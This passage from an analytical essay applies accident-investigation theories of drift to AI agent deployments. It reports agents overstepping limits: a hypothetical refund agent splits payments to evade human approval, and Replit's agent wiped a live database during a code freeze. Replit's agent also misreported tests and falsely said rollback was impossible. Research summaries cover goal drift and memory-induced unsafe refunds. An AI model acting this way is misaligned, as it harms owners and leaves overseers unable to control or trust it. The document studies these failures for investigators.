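These notions apply fairly directly to agents. The table compares the laser theatre with the online shop's refund agent, which paid a $300 claim in two $150 payments.

| Variety | Laser theatre | Refund agent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | The distant supervisor thinks the policy suits the theatre | The manager thinks a person sees every claim above $200 | Design documents, emails, interviews with staff |
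| Prescribed | The written laser policy | The refund policy and the system prompt | Dated versions of both |
| Disclosed | Staff tell the supervisor that they follow every rule | The agent reports "refund completed within policy" | The agent's messages, summaries and notes |
| Done | Staff work around the policy | Two payments leave the account and no person reviews the claim | The payment system's own log |

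One transcript can cover three of these. The system prompt is work as prescribed, and the closing message is work as disclosed. The tool calls and their results are evidence of work as done, but not proof, because a tool call is a request that the payment system may have rejected or carried out twice. The reasoning trace is harder to classify, and whether it reveals why an agent acted is a separate question.

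Where a record is stored doesn't determine which variety it belongs to. If the agent types "photo checked" into the shop's claims database, the entry is still the agent's own statement, like the second nurse's signature. An entry that the photo service generates when something opens the image is better evidence that the agent at least retrieved it.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X almost every day. He was enthusiastic at first, but in the second week he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check of one piece of code. He also said that it had filled a database with about 4,000 invented people.

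Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent in writing to change nothing without permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database. Lemkin questioned the agent and published screenshots of its replies. In them, the agent said that it had ignored the freeze, that records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies had been lost, and that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty.

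It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which would return the database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin later tried one, and it worked.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable and said that users could restore a whole project with one click. Replit began separating development and production databases, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an internal review of the cause.

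Lemkin imagined that declaring a freeze would stop changes. The freeze was work as prescribed, and Lemkin was entitled to impose it because the application was his. No technical limit enforced it, so the deletion was technically permitted but unauthorized. Lemkin later concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and reported that the agent had broken the freeze again soon after.

Work as disclosed differed from work as done both before and after the deletion. Before it, according to Lemkin, the agent made the software look better than it was, and afterwards it made the damage look worse. The second falsehood was potentially more harmful because it could have led Lemkin to give up on data that was still recoverable. In Leveson's terms, Lemkin had a way to intervene but had false information about whether it would work.

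Ignorance is a simpler explanation for the agent's claim about the rollback than a lie to protect itself, which is how Lemkin read much of its behaviour. The claim made the agent's mistake look irreparable, so it would have done little to protect the agent. One of the repairs Masad announced was to make the agent search Replit's documentation, which suggests that it had lacked correct information about the restore function.

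Press reports often repeated the agent's confession as the explanation of the incident, but it is work as disclosed and needs the same caution. The agent made it in the same exchange as the false claim about the rollback. Masad's statement confirms the deletion, and the successful restore shows that the data was recoverable. The agent's account is the only public evidence for the number of records, the empty queries and the "panic". Replit's logs could settle the first two, but no database log could confirm the panic.

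### Where agents differ from workers

When a nurse gives a puzzling dose, an investigator can ask about it a week later. In one case in the infusion study, observers found a 1,000 mg bottle of paracetamol running into a patient whose prescription was for 675 mg. It looked like an overdose until the nurse explained that she had removed 325 mg first, as was usual on that ward. The removal was not marked on the bottle or in any record, so the observers had to learn of it from her.

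An agent cannot normally do this. A new session starts with no memory of the old one beyond any stored notes. If the investigator asks why the agent split the refund, the model will write a new explanation based on whatever records are in its input. Even within the original session, as with Replit, the agent may have little information beyond the conversation so far. Investigators can question the people around an agent as witnesses, but they should treat the agent's account of its own past as a lead to check.

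A tolerated adjustment is riskier when many copies of an agent make it. If a shortcut goes badly wrong once in 10,000 uses, a nurse who takes it five times a day, 200 days a year, would work for ten years on average before it hurt anyone. If 10,000 copies of an agent each take it once a day, it would cause harm about once a day. The copies also share a model, so a condition that makes the shortcut fail for one may make it fail for many at the same time. Practice varied widely between hospitals in the infusion study, and a bad habit in one need not have existed in the next. But an investigator who finds an unsafe adjustment in an agent at one company should ask whether other companies using the same model and a similar scaffold have it too.

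Hollnagel's third premise is also less well supported for agents, because it rests on long experience of skilled people whose adjustments mostly help. Investigators have to establish whether an agent's adjustments mostly help in each deployment, and a new version of the model can change the answer. Hollnagel's view appeals partly because it protects workers from blame for coping with bad rules. That is a reason to treat the engineer who approved the agent's command fairly, but it doesn't justify leniency towards the command itself.

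Investigators of AI agents can have much better records of everyday work than the infusion researchers had. The infusion researchers had to train observers and send them to the wards, where they spent about a day in each clinical area and saw only the infusions running at the time. Patient Safety Learning adds that people behave differently when someone is watching. An operator that keeps its agents' transcripts can look back at every run, including the thousands in which nothing went wrong. In the refund case, investigators can count how often the agent split payments on ordinary claims before deciding what the split on the broken lamp shows.

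## How safe practice drifts toward accidents: the theories and their cases

Safety researchers use "drift" to mean a gradual widening of the gap between approved and actual practice, in steps that each seem acceptable when taken. Within a few years, a practice that was rare or forbidden can become one that nobody questions. The best-known accounts of drift come from four people. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with a known fault (1996). Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how pressure to reduce cost and effort pushes work toward the limits of safety (1997). Scott Snook, a US Army officer, examined how American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters (2000). Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, developed the idea of "drift into failure" (2011) and applied it to the crash of Alaska Airlines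 flight 261. The four disagree about what drifts and why, so an investigator needs different evidence depending on which account fits the case.

### Pressure toward a boundary

Like Hollnagel, Rasmussen (1997) starts *Risk management in a dynamic society* from the observation that people practically never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants, for example, can go on strike by following every rule. Every job leaves people some choice over how to do it, and Rasmussen pictures these choices as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload is more than people will accept, or the work is no longer safe.

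Inside this space people keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. The variations alone would have no overall direction, but managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures push the work toward the third boundary. Safety campaigns push it away from that boundary, but only while someone keeps them up.

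People often cannot tell how close they are to the boundary, because hazardous systems have several layers of protection. When one layer lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so whoever let it lapse gets no warning. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on which protections other people have already weakened.

Rasmussen's main case is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had all reduced the ship's stability. The company had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and put its crews under time pressure. Each department was trying to do its own job cheaply, and none could see the combined effect of their decisions.

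Rasmussen concludes that if someone had prevented the final error, another would probably have set off the accident later. Widening safety margins is an unreliable remedy because people adapt and use up the extra room. Rasmussen would prefer to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. But the evidence for migration is weaker than the evidence for the combined effect of decisions. Rasmussen draws on court reports, and the diagram of the Zeebrugge decisions has no dates, so it shows how the decisions combined but not that the company's practice moved further from an earlier standard over time.

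### Accepting a known fault before Challenger

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed the joint, and NASA had known for years that the gas could damage them.

One explanation is that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan came to reject it. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that no one was playing "Russian roulette", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced engineers and managers alike that it was safe to fly. Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a new edition of the 1996 book, calls the process the normalization of deviance. It was a cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged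 it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The main steps were these:

- **November 1981.** On the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers worked on the heat-resistant putty that shielded the rings. Later flights had less damage or none, so the problem seemed solved.
- **1984.** Erosion returned on several flights, all of which landed safely. Engineers came to see it as normal and predictable.
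- **January 1985.** After the coldest launch so far, with the joints at about 53°F (12°C), engineers found that gas had got past primary rings. Such cold was so unusual in Florida that they did not expect it to recur.
- **April 1985.** A primary ring failed to seal and the backup eroded as well. NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for each flight. Vaughan told Retro Report, in *lessons from the challenger tragedy*, that even with the worst erosion so far the joint had not failed, and that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".
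- **27 January 1986.** With freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm limit softened into the remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

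At each step people compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time. Suppose they accept anything at most $d$ worse than that. If $s_0$ is the original standard, then after $n$ rounds they may accept

$$s_n = s_0 + nd,$$

although no single step was larger than $d$. If they had compared every case with $s_0$, they would never have accepted anything worse than $s_0 + d$. That comparison requires a baseline, a fixed, dated record of approved or earlier behaviour.

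Money and schedules mattered too, but less directly than in Rasmussen's account. NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which required frequent launches. But schedule pressure outweighed safety concerns only when the evidence of danger was ambiguous. As Vaughan points out in *System Effects*, NASA did stop flights to repair clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine.

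People throughout the agency knew about the O-ring problem, and no one needed to hide it. Before each launch, a four-level review examined the risks, but the upper levels depended on the analysis of the engineers whose judgement they were reviewing. NASA's internal safety staff could not run independent tests. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The information was available, but the way the organisation divided work made it hard for overseers to see how serious the problem was.

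Vaughan could check what people had believed before the accident because the reviews had produced so many documents. The commission that investigated the accident had left engineering papers and more than 9,000 pages of interviews in the US National Archives, and she began interviewing key people herself in 1992. Launch criteria and waivers are evidence of NASA's rules, while the engineers' analyses, written before anyone knew the outcome, are evidence of how they applied those rules.

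### Local habits over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 peacekeepers on board. Investigators worked on the case for almost two years with virtually unlimited resources but, as Snook recounts in *Friendly Fire*, no culprit emerged. Snook's explanation is practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It has four stages:

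1. In 1991, planners wrote detailed rules for a no-fly zone over northern Iraq, on the assumption that the units involved would depend closely on each other.
2. Units started work under these rules. From day to day they seldom depended on each other, so many of the rules seemed stricter than necessary.
3. Over almost three years, each unit adapted its practice to its own task. Nothing went wrong, because the units rarely got in each other's way.
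4. On 14 April the units suddenly did depend on each other, and each expected the others to act according to the original plan.

The written orders required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews often flew in first. On the day of the accident, the helicopters were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters and were sending an identification code meant for flights outside the zone. The fighter pilots received no valid reply to their electronic checks, flew past to identify the helicopters by sight, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. Controllers aboard a radar plane were responsible for both groups but did not stop the fighters.

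These habits made sense to the people who had them. Helicopter crews flew low and their plans often changed at short notice, so their flights fitted poorly into a daily schedule that the Air Force wrote mainly for jets. Snook argues that the accident happened with everyone behaving much as one would expect. It didn't require anyone to be short of money or cutting corners.

Practical drift leaves a poorer record than NASA's launch reviews did, because nobody records when a habit begins. The orders show what the rules were, but to learn what people actually did, Snook had to rely heavily on what crews and controllers told investigators afterwards. Those accounts are work as disclosed, and they may be wrong about when a habit started.

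### The jackscrew of flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In an MD-83's tail, a motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a metal nut to tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing that controls whether the nose points up or down. On Flight 261, the nut's threads had worn away. Mechanics are supposed to prevent this by greasing the assembly and measuring, in an "end play check", how much the nut and screw can move against each other.

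The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003), traces how often the airline required mechanics to grease the jackscrew.

| Date | Interval in flight hours | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | At every second "B check", a routine inspection every 350 hours |
| March 1987 | 500 | B checks move to every 500 hours, with greasing at each one |
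| July 1988 | 1,000 | The airline abolishes B checks and moves greasing to every eighth "A check", a smaller inspection every 125 hours |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | A checks move to every 150 hours |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | A checks move to every 200 hours |
| July 1996 | About 2,550 | Greasing gets its own schedule, every eight months, with no limit on flight hours |

The interval between end play checks grew as well, from 5,000 hours in 1985 to about 6,400 in 1988 and about 9,550 in 1996.

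Most of these changes did not look like decisions about the jackscrew. In 1991 and 1994, greasing was still due at every eighth A check, and the airline lengthened only the interval between A checks. In 1996, new guidance from the manufacturer allowed 3,600 hours, so the airline's 2,550 looked cautious. The people who wrote that guidance had not considered the manufacturer's earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours or consulted the engineers who designed the part. For the 1996 change to end play checks, the airline gave its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the maintenance histories of five aircraft out of a little over 40. Neither the airline nor the FAA looked separately at each affected task. The NTSB could not determine what justification, if any, the airline had given for extending the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

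Part of the change happened without anyone deciding on it. An aircraft's parts wear with use, but the airline had set some limits in months, and its planes were flying more hours each month. In 1996 the interval between end play checks grew from 26 to 30 months, which was an increase of 15% in months but about half in flight hours.

The accident aircraft had its last end play check in September 1997. A mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch, the permitted maximum, and the work card called for a replacement. The airline did not keep the part in stock. Three days later, the lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the instruction, because a reading at the limit was still within it, and ordered a new measurement. The result was 0.033 inch five times in a row, and the plane went back into service. The NTSB later found that such measurements could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inch. The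 next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash.

The NTSB compared the airline's written rules, set out in its intervals, task cards and manuals, with evidence of actual practice from the wreckage and the mechanics. According to maintenance records, someone had greased the jackscrew in September 1999, four months before the crash. Yet investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw, and the passage that should have carried fresh grease into the nut contained a dry, claylike residue. The mechanic responsible said the whole job took about an hour, while the manufacturer's figure was more than four person-hours. About 40% of the other grease fittings on the same task card held dry or partly dry grease. Fittings on the rudder, which another mechanic had greased eight months earlier, were mostly in better condition.

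The NTSB therefore concluded that mechanics had missed or botched at least the last greasing, and probably more than one. Most of the airline's fleet had no excessive wear on the same 2,550-hour schedule, so the interval alone did not wear out the nut. But a longer interval makes a missed greasing more dangerous. A plane that misses one on this schedule goes 5,100 hours without fresh grease, compared with 1,000 hours on a 500-hour schedule.

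Dekker's article *Why we need new accident models*, which preceded the 2011 book, treats the longer intervals as central to the accident. A manager can immediately measure the time and money saved by extending an interval, but nobody can easily measure the loss of safety. Every uneventful flight then makes the extension seem harmless. The bodies meant to keep the aircraft safe, including the regulator and the committees that set maintenance standards, contributed to the drift by approving each step. The book adds that some technology is "unruly", in the words of the reader's notes *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, and that small early conditions can have large effects much later.

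Dekker writes of the end play extensions, "No rules were violated, no laws broken". The FAA did approve the 1996 extension, although it took the interval well past the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours. But the same was not true of all the airline's maintenance. The airline had switched to a new grease without all the signatures its procedure required, and after the crash FAA inspectors found that its maintenance manual did not match what its staff did.

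### Where the four accounts differ

| Account | What moves | What people notice | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Practice, in many departments at once | Their own part, but not the combined effect | Pressure to save money and effort |
| Vaughan | The standard of acceptable risk, through official decisions | The fault itself, which they judge to be safe | Ambiguous evidence, under pressure to keep to a schedule |
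| Snook | Practice, while the written rules stay the same | Their own unit's habits, but not those of other units | Local adaptation to the task |
| Dekker | Mainly the rules, with official approval | Each step, but not the total distance | Scarcity and competition, with technology nobody fully understands |

An investigator can find Snook's kind of drift by comparing current practice with the written procedure. The same comparison would miss most of what happened at NASA and much of what happened at Alaska Airlines, because the approved standards had changed too. A mechanic who greased a jackscrew after 2,500 hours in 1999 would have complied with the rule then in force, even though that interval was five times the 1987 limit. The investigator therefore also has to compare the current rule with an earlier version whose date is known.

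The accounts also lead to different questions for witnesses. *Drifting into failure* (Pruchnicki and Dekker, 2013) describes the period before an accident as one of growing but "essentially unrecognised" risk. In Vaughan's account, people had recognised the problem and discussed it at length. NASA's engineers all knew about the erosion, so asking them why they thought it was safe would have been more useful than asking whether they knew about it.

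Snook's case counts against including scarcity in the definition of drift, because units can drift apart simply because each does its own job well. Scarcity seems to matter in the other three cases, but it was present for years before each accident, so it cannot explain the timing.

### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a problem for any theory that finds warning signs in the years before an accident. Slight O-ring erosion looks ominous to anyone who knows what happened to Challenger, but to an engineer in 1984 it was one of many oddities on an experimental vehicle that had them on every mission.

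Vaughan and Dekker both stress this and use it to explain why sensible people did not stop. But hindsight can also mislead the researcher. Someone who knows that the jackscrew failed will look up its history and pass over hundreds of other parts whose intervals also grew.

Records made at the time are the best protection against hindsight. The crossed-out work card shows that in September 1997, before the crash, at least two people thought the nut needed replacing. The mechanic's later statement that he had never seen a jackscrew so worn is weaker evidence, because he made it after 88 people had died. Much of the evidence for Snook's account also dates from after the event it explains.

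Drift can also sometimes be seen before an accident. In 1996 anyone at Alaska Airlines could have calculated that the greasing interval was 3.6 times as long as in 1985 (2,550 flight hours, up from 700). The increase didn't show that the new interval was dangerous, but it was a reason to ask for evidence that it was safe.

### Cases that ended badly

All four researchers built their theories on disasters. As with the discrepancies in the infusion study, small steps before an accident do little to explain it if they are just as common when no accident follows.

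A survey in The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) allows a rare comparison between airlines. After the crash, the FAA had airlines inspect the jackscrews of similar aircraft.

| Airline | Greasing interval in flight hours | Aircraft with reportable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne Express | 500 | 0 of 73 |
| American | 900 | None |
| Hawaiian | 1,000 | 3 of 15 |
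| US Airways | 2,500 | 0 of 62 |
| Alaska | About 2,500 | 6 of 34 |

US Airways had the same interval as Alaska and no reportable problems. If each of its aircraft had had Alaska's chance of a problem, 6 in 34, the probability of finding none in 62 would have been

$$\left(\tfrac{28}{34}\right)^{62} \approx 0.000006.$$

So the interval alone does not explain Alaska's results. Hawaiian had a relatively short interval, yet one of its aircraft had severe wear, which the NTSB traced to blasting grit that had got into the grease.

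Defenders of the theory can answer that drift reduces a safety margin, and that an organisation with a thin margin may still go years without an accident. US Airways may have greased its jackscrews properly every time. That answer is fair and agrees with the NTSB's reasoning. But if drift need not lead to harm, then harm can't be the evidence for drift, and someone has to measure the margin directly.

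*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) addresses the problem of selection by comparing NASA with an organisation that had stayed safe, US air traffic control, which also works to tight schedules and has long been short of government money. Vaughan observed and interviewed controllers at four facilities in 2000 and 2001, in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, and again in 2017, when they were coping with new automation and too few staff. The system had kept its safety record throughout, so scarcity does not lead to disaster by itself. It may matter that controllers handle standardised aircraft, while the shuttle was experimental and its engineers often had to work out what a new kind of damage meant. A comparison of only two organisations cannot show how much that difference explains.

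### Can any history be told as drift?

Suppose an airline has 100 maintenance tasks and changes each task's interval five times, lengthening or shortening it at random. On average, about three of the 100 intervals will have been lengthened every time, since $100/2^5 \approx 3$. A writer who can choose any of the tasks will almost always find a story of steady decline. Such stories are even easier to find at real airlines. According to the Seattle Times, airlines usually lengthen an interval when they change it, because they start with cautious schedules and learn how parts wear. Nearly every part of an airliner may therefore have a history like the jackscrew's.

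The choice of starting point matters just as much. Dekker starts from the 300 to 350 hours in a 1964 internal document from the manufacturer, which makes the final interval about eight times as long. The manufacturer's first planning documents for airlines recommended 600 to 900 hours. The interval grew 3.6-fold from Alaska's own 700 hours in 1985. The airline was greasing more often than the manufacturer's 1996 guidance called for.

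Dekker's version also leaves out a reduction in the interval, which fell from 700 to 500 hours in 1987 according to the NTSB's chronology. Dekker has it rising to 1,000 hours that year. He also starts the end play checks at 2,500 hours, while the earliest interval in the airline's records is 5,000. These are probably honest mistakes, but both make the drift look longer and steadier than it was.

*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) makes a more basic criticism. It calls drift a "mystifying construct" that treats an earlier rule as optimal and any departure from it as a failure, while neglecting engineering design and the economic reasons people have for improving their work. Snook seems to have had a related doubt. In a heading in the last chapter of his book, he asks whether practical drift is really "sailing", which involves steering.

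This criticism is right about careless uses of the word. But a baseline only has to be a rule or practice that people actually followed at a known date, so that others can check how far things have moved since. It does not have to be the best possible rule, and whether the movement was harmful is a separate question.

Drift differs from ordinary learning in the evidence behind each step. An airline that measures wear, finds little, and then extends the interval has learned something. Alaska told The Seattle Times that its interval rested on "demonstrated reliability". But airlines did not have to record end play measurements that fell within the limits, so Alaska could not easily have noticed that one nut was wearing unusually fast. Its evidence was largely an absence of reported problems, which the NTSB rejected as grounds for extending the interval of a critical task.

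### What would show that a claim of drift is false

A claim of drift is worth making only if some finding could refute it. Any of the following would:

- **The gap was there from the start.** If the helicopter crews had entered the zone before the fighters from the first week, their practice did not drift away from the orders. It never matched them.
- **The change came in one jump.** A single decision that accounts for nearly all of the change needs its own explanation.
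- **The steps had no direction.** If an interval rises and falls and ends near its starting point, it has varied without drifting.
- **The people who took the steps thought them unacceptable at the time.** If they hid what they were doing or knowingly broke a rule they believed in, the right word is violation.

Drift may also have occurred without contributing to the accident. To refute the claim that drift contributed, an investigator would have to show that the accident would have been just as likely under the earlier practice.

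The greasing intervals of flight 261 pass these tests, though less neatly than in Dekker's account. After the reversal of 1987, all four changes lengthened the interval. They were not all small, since the first doubled it and the last added 950 hours, almost half of the total increase from 500 hours. Nobody has shown that the greasing itself drifted, because the evidence establishes that a mechanic did the job badly in 1999, but not that mechanics at the same base had once done it well.

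Challenger fits normalization of deviance for the years up to 1985, when engineers recorded their reasons for accepting each new level of damage. The decision to launch fits less well, because several engineers thought launching was unacceptable and said so the night before. Normalization helps explain why they lacked the data to win the argument, but they were overruled in a dispute about the risk.

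The causal claim is strongest for the end play checks. If Alaska had kept to the manufacturer's limit in flight hours, the accident aircraft would have had another check 1,800 to 2,000 flight hours before the crash. The NTSB concluded that mechanics could have found the worn nut then. A measurement error might still have hidden the wear, but the airline's extended interval did not require a check at that point.

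## What can drift in an AI agent deployment

An AI agent's behavior can drift from what people approved because of a change to the model, a note in the agent's memory, a looser permission setting, or a supervisor who no longer opens the weekly report. Before looking for the cause, an investigator has to show that the behavior has drifted. Comparing each month only with the one before can miss even a large change if it happens gradually.

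### Six months of split refunds

Suppose the online shop's refund agent handles 2,000 claims a month. In six successive months it splits 4, 8, 14, 22, 32 and 44 of them into payments small enough to avoid human approval. A manager can check whether two months differ with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the size of difference that chance typically produces. If the agent splits $x_1$ of $n_1$ claims in one month and $x_2$ of $n_2$ in another, then

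$$z = \frac{x_2/n_2 - x_1/n_1}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{x_1+x_2}{n_1+n_2}.$$

By convention, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real difference, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero only about one time in 20.

| Month | Split claims | z against the month before | z against the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
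| 1 | 4 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.28 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 22 | 1.34 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.37 | 4.69 |
| 6 | 44 | 1.39 | 5.81 |

For the first and last months, $\hat p = 48/4000 = 0.012$ and $z = 0.020/0.00344 \approx 5.8$. The formula is rough with only four splits in the first month, but the rise to 44 would not look like chance under a better test either.

Splits become eleven times as common, but a manager who compares each month with the one before never gets a warning, while comparing each month with the first gives one in the third month. Because making five comparisons raises the risk of a false alarm, a cautious manager might set the threshold at 2.58, which delays the warning to the fourth month. Either way, the manager needs a fixed baseline, here the first month's figures. A test for a trend across all six months would also find the rise, but only if someone had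 kept the early figures.

The same problem can arise when operators test software updates. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring the share of test requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the case to a human. If each of ten updates changes 2% of the outcomes, each looks minor, but the latest version may differ from the original on up to 20%. An operator who keeps the original version's outcomes can measure this total difference directly.

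The monthly count of split claims can rise even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. If the number of claims above $200 had grown from 100 to 1,100 a month, an increase from 4 split claims to 44 would mean the agent split 4% of them in both the first month and the last. The investigator should also calculate the percentage of claims large enough to need approval that the agent split.

### Seven places to look

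The table lists the parts of a deployment that can move, with a way in which each could increase split refunds.

| What moves | Example in the refund case | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A new version more often finds ways around a limit | Version names in transcripts; dated answers to a fixed set of test questions |
| The agent's aim within a long run | After hundreds of claims in one session, the agent puts closing them ahead of the refund policy | The point in each transcript at which splits begin |
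| Memory and context | A stored note recommends splitting, or a summary leaves out the limit | Dated copies of notes and summaries |
| Permissions | An engineer lifts a cap on payments per customer to clear a backlog | The history of the settings |
| Surrounding systems | The queue for human approval gets slower, or large claims become more common | Change logs, waiting times and the mix of claims |
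| Supervisors' attention | The team leader stops opening the weekly report | Approval settings, time spent on each approval, interruptions |
| Habits passed between agents | A new agent continues from a transcript full of split refunds | The text handed over with the task |

### The model

Developers replace models with new versions, and companies fine-tune models by training them further on a smaller set of data for a particular job. Fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to that job. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Tests measured whether the models sought resources beyond what a task needed, accepted being stopped, and refused harmful requests. Training on harmful advice increased self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful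 requests far more than training on correct advice did.

One of the two models reasons before it answers, and its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who shortens or disables reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier safety tests missed. Kaplan produced these changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes them.

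Models can also drift when they train themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had two models train for 200 steps on coding tasks they generated themselves, and tested the models' safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and the researchers saw such declines even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

The version name in a transcript is weak evidence that the model stayed the same, because a provider may update a model without renaming it. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An operator can detect such a change by regularly asking the model the same test questions and recording the answers with their dates and the reasoning setting used.

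### Long runs and inherited habits

During a long run, the agent's own earlier actions and other people's messages build up in its context, the text the model receives at each step, and the instruction that set the goal becomes a small part of that text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether this makes agents abandon their goal. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with one stated goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The agents received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch to it.

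The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. It is $\phi_b - \phi_e$, or zero if that is negative, where $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline run and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. Over 20 pairs of runs per setting, four models with a plainly worded goal averaged between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced the scores substantially.

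*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models or model variants on the profit version, and all of them kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o-mini, the only older model in the comparison, still drifted.

Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after a run in which it drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Some other models seemed to identify the right goal but did not fully return to it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. A model that passes its own tests can thus still continue the drift in work it takes over from another model. The takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so it is uncertain how far this generalises. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients,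 nearly all the models recovered.

Newer models can still drift without a handover. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 tasks in random order. In one version, the rule required agents to save time by reusing a stored login check, while the code contained comments in favor of checking again each time. Across ten runs, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule at the start to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Two other models rarely broke this rule. Because the order was random, harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise, but the agent's having read more of the comments by then might.

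GPT-5 mini moved toward stricter security in this test, which many engineers would welcome. It was still a deviation, because the agent had no authority to override the rule. An investigator should record the deviation and judge separately whether the rule was good.

Agents on long runs sometimes break down abruptly instead of deteriorating gradually. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These meltdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was. Some published figures for steady decline are also weaker evidence than they look. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions, but that number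 comes from a simulation of how drift might develop.

### Memory and context

An agent that stores notes on past work can learn a bad habit from them even if its model doesn't change. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversations between a customer-service agent and its users, and tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs from the preceding ten rounds contained one unreasonable refund, for which the agent had received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

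An investigator can test whether memory caused the behaviour by running the same requests without it. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues gave models records of past work in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models then acted against the interests of the customer or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the records. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found far less unsafe behaviour without the memory.

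An agent can also lose information it needs. Many scaffolds compact a long conversation into a summary, which may leave out a rule. This resembles the case of the Meta researcher whose agent lost the instruction to wait before deleting emails. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested three models on five tasks, placing the same rule in different parts of the input and comparing violations before and after compaction. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. They did not rise when it was in the system prompt, which the scaffold preserved. An investigator therefore needs both the original conversation and the summary the model received.

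### Permissions and supervision

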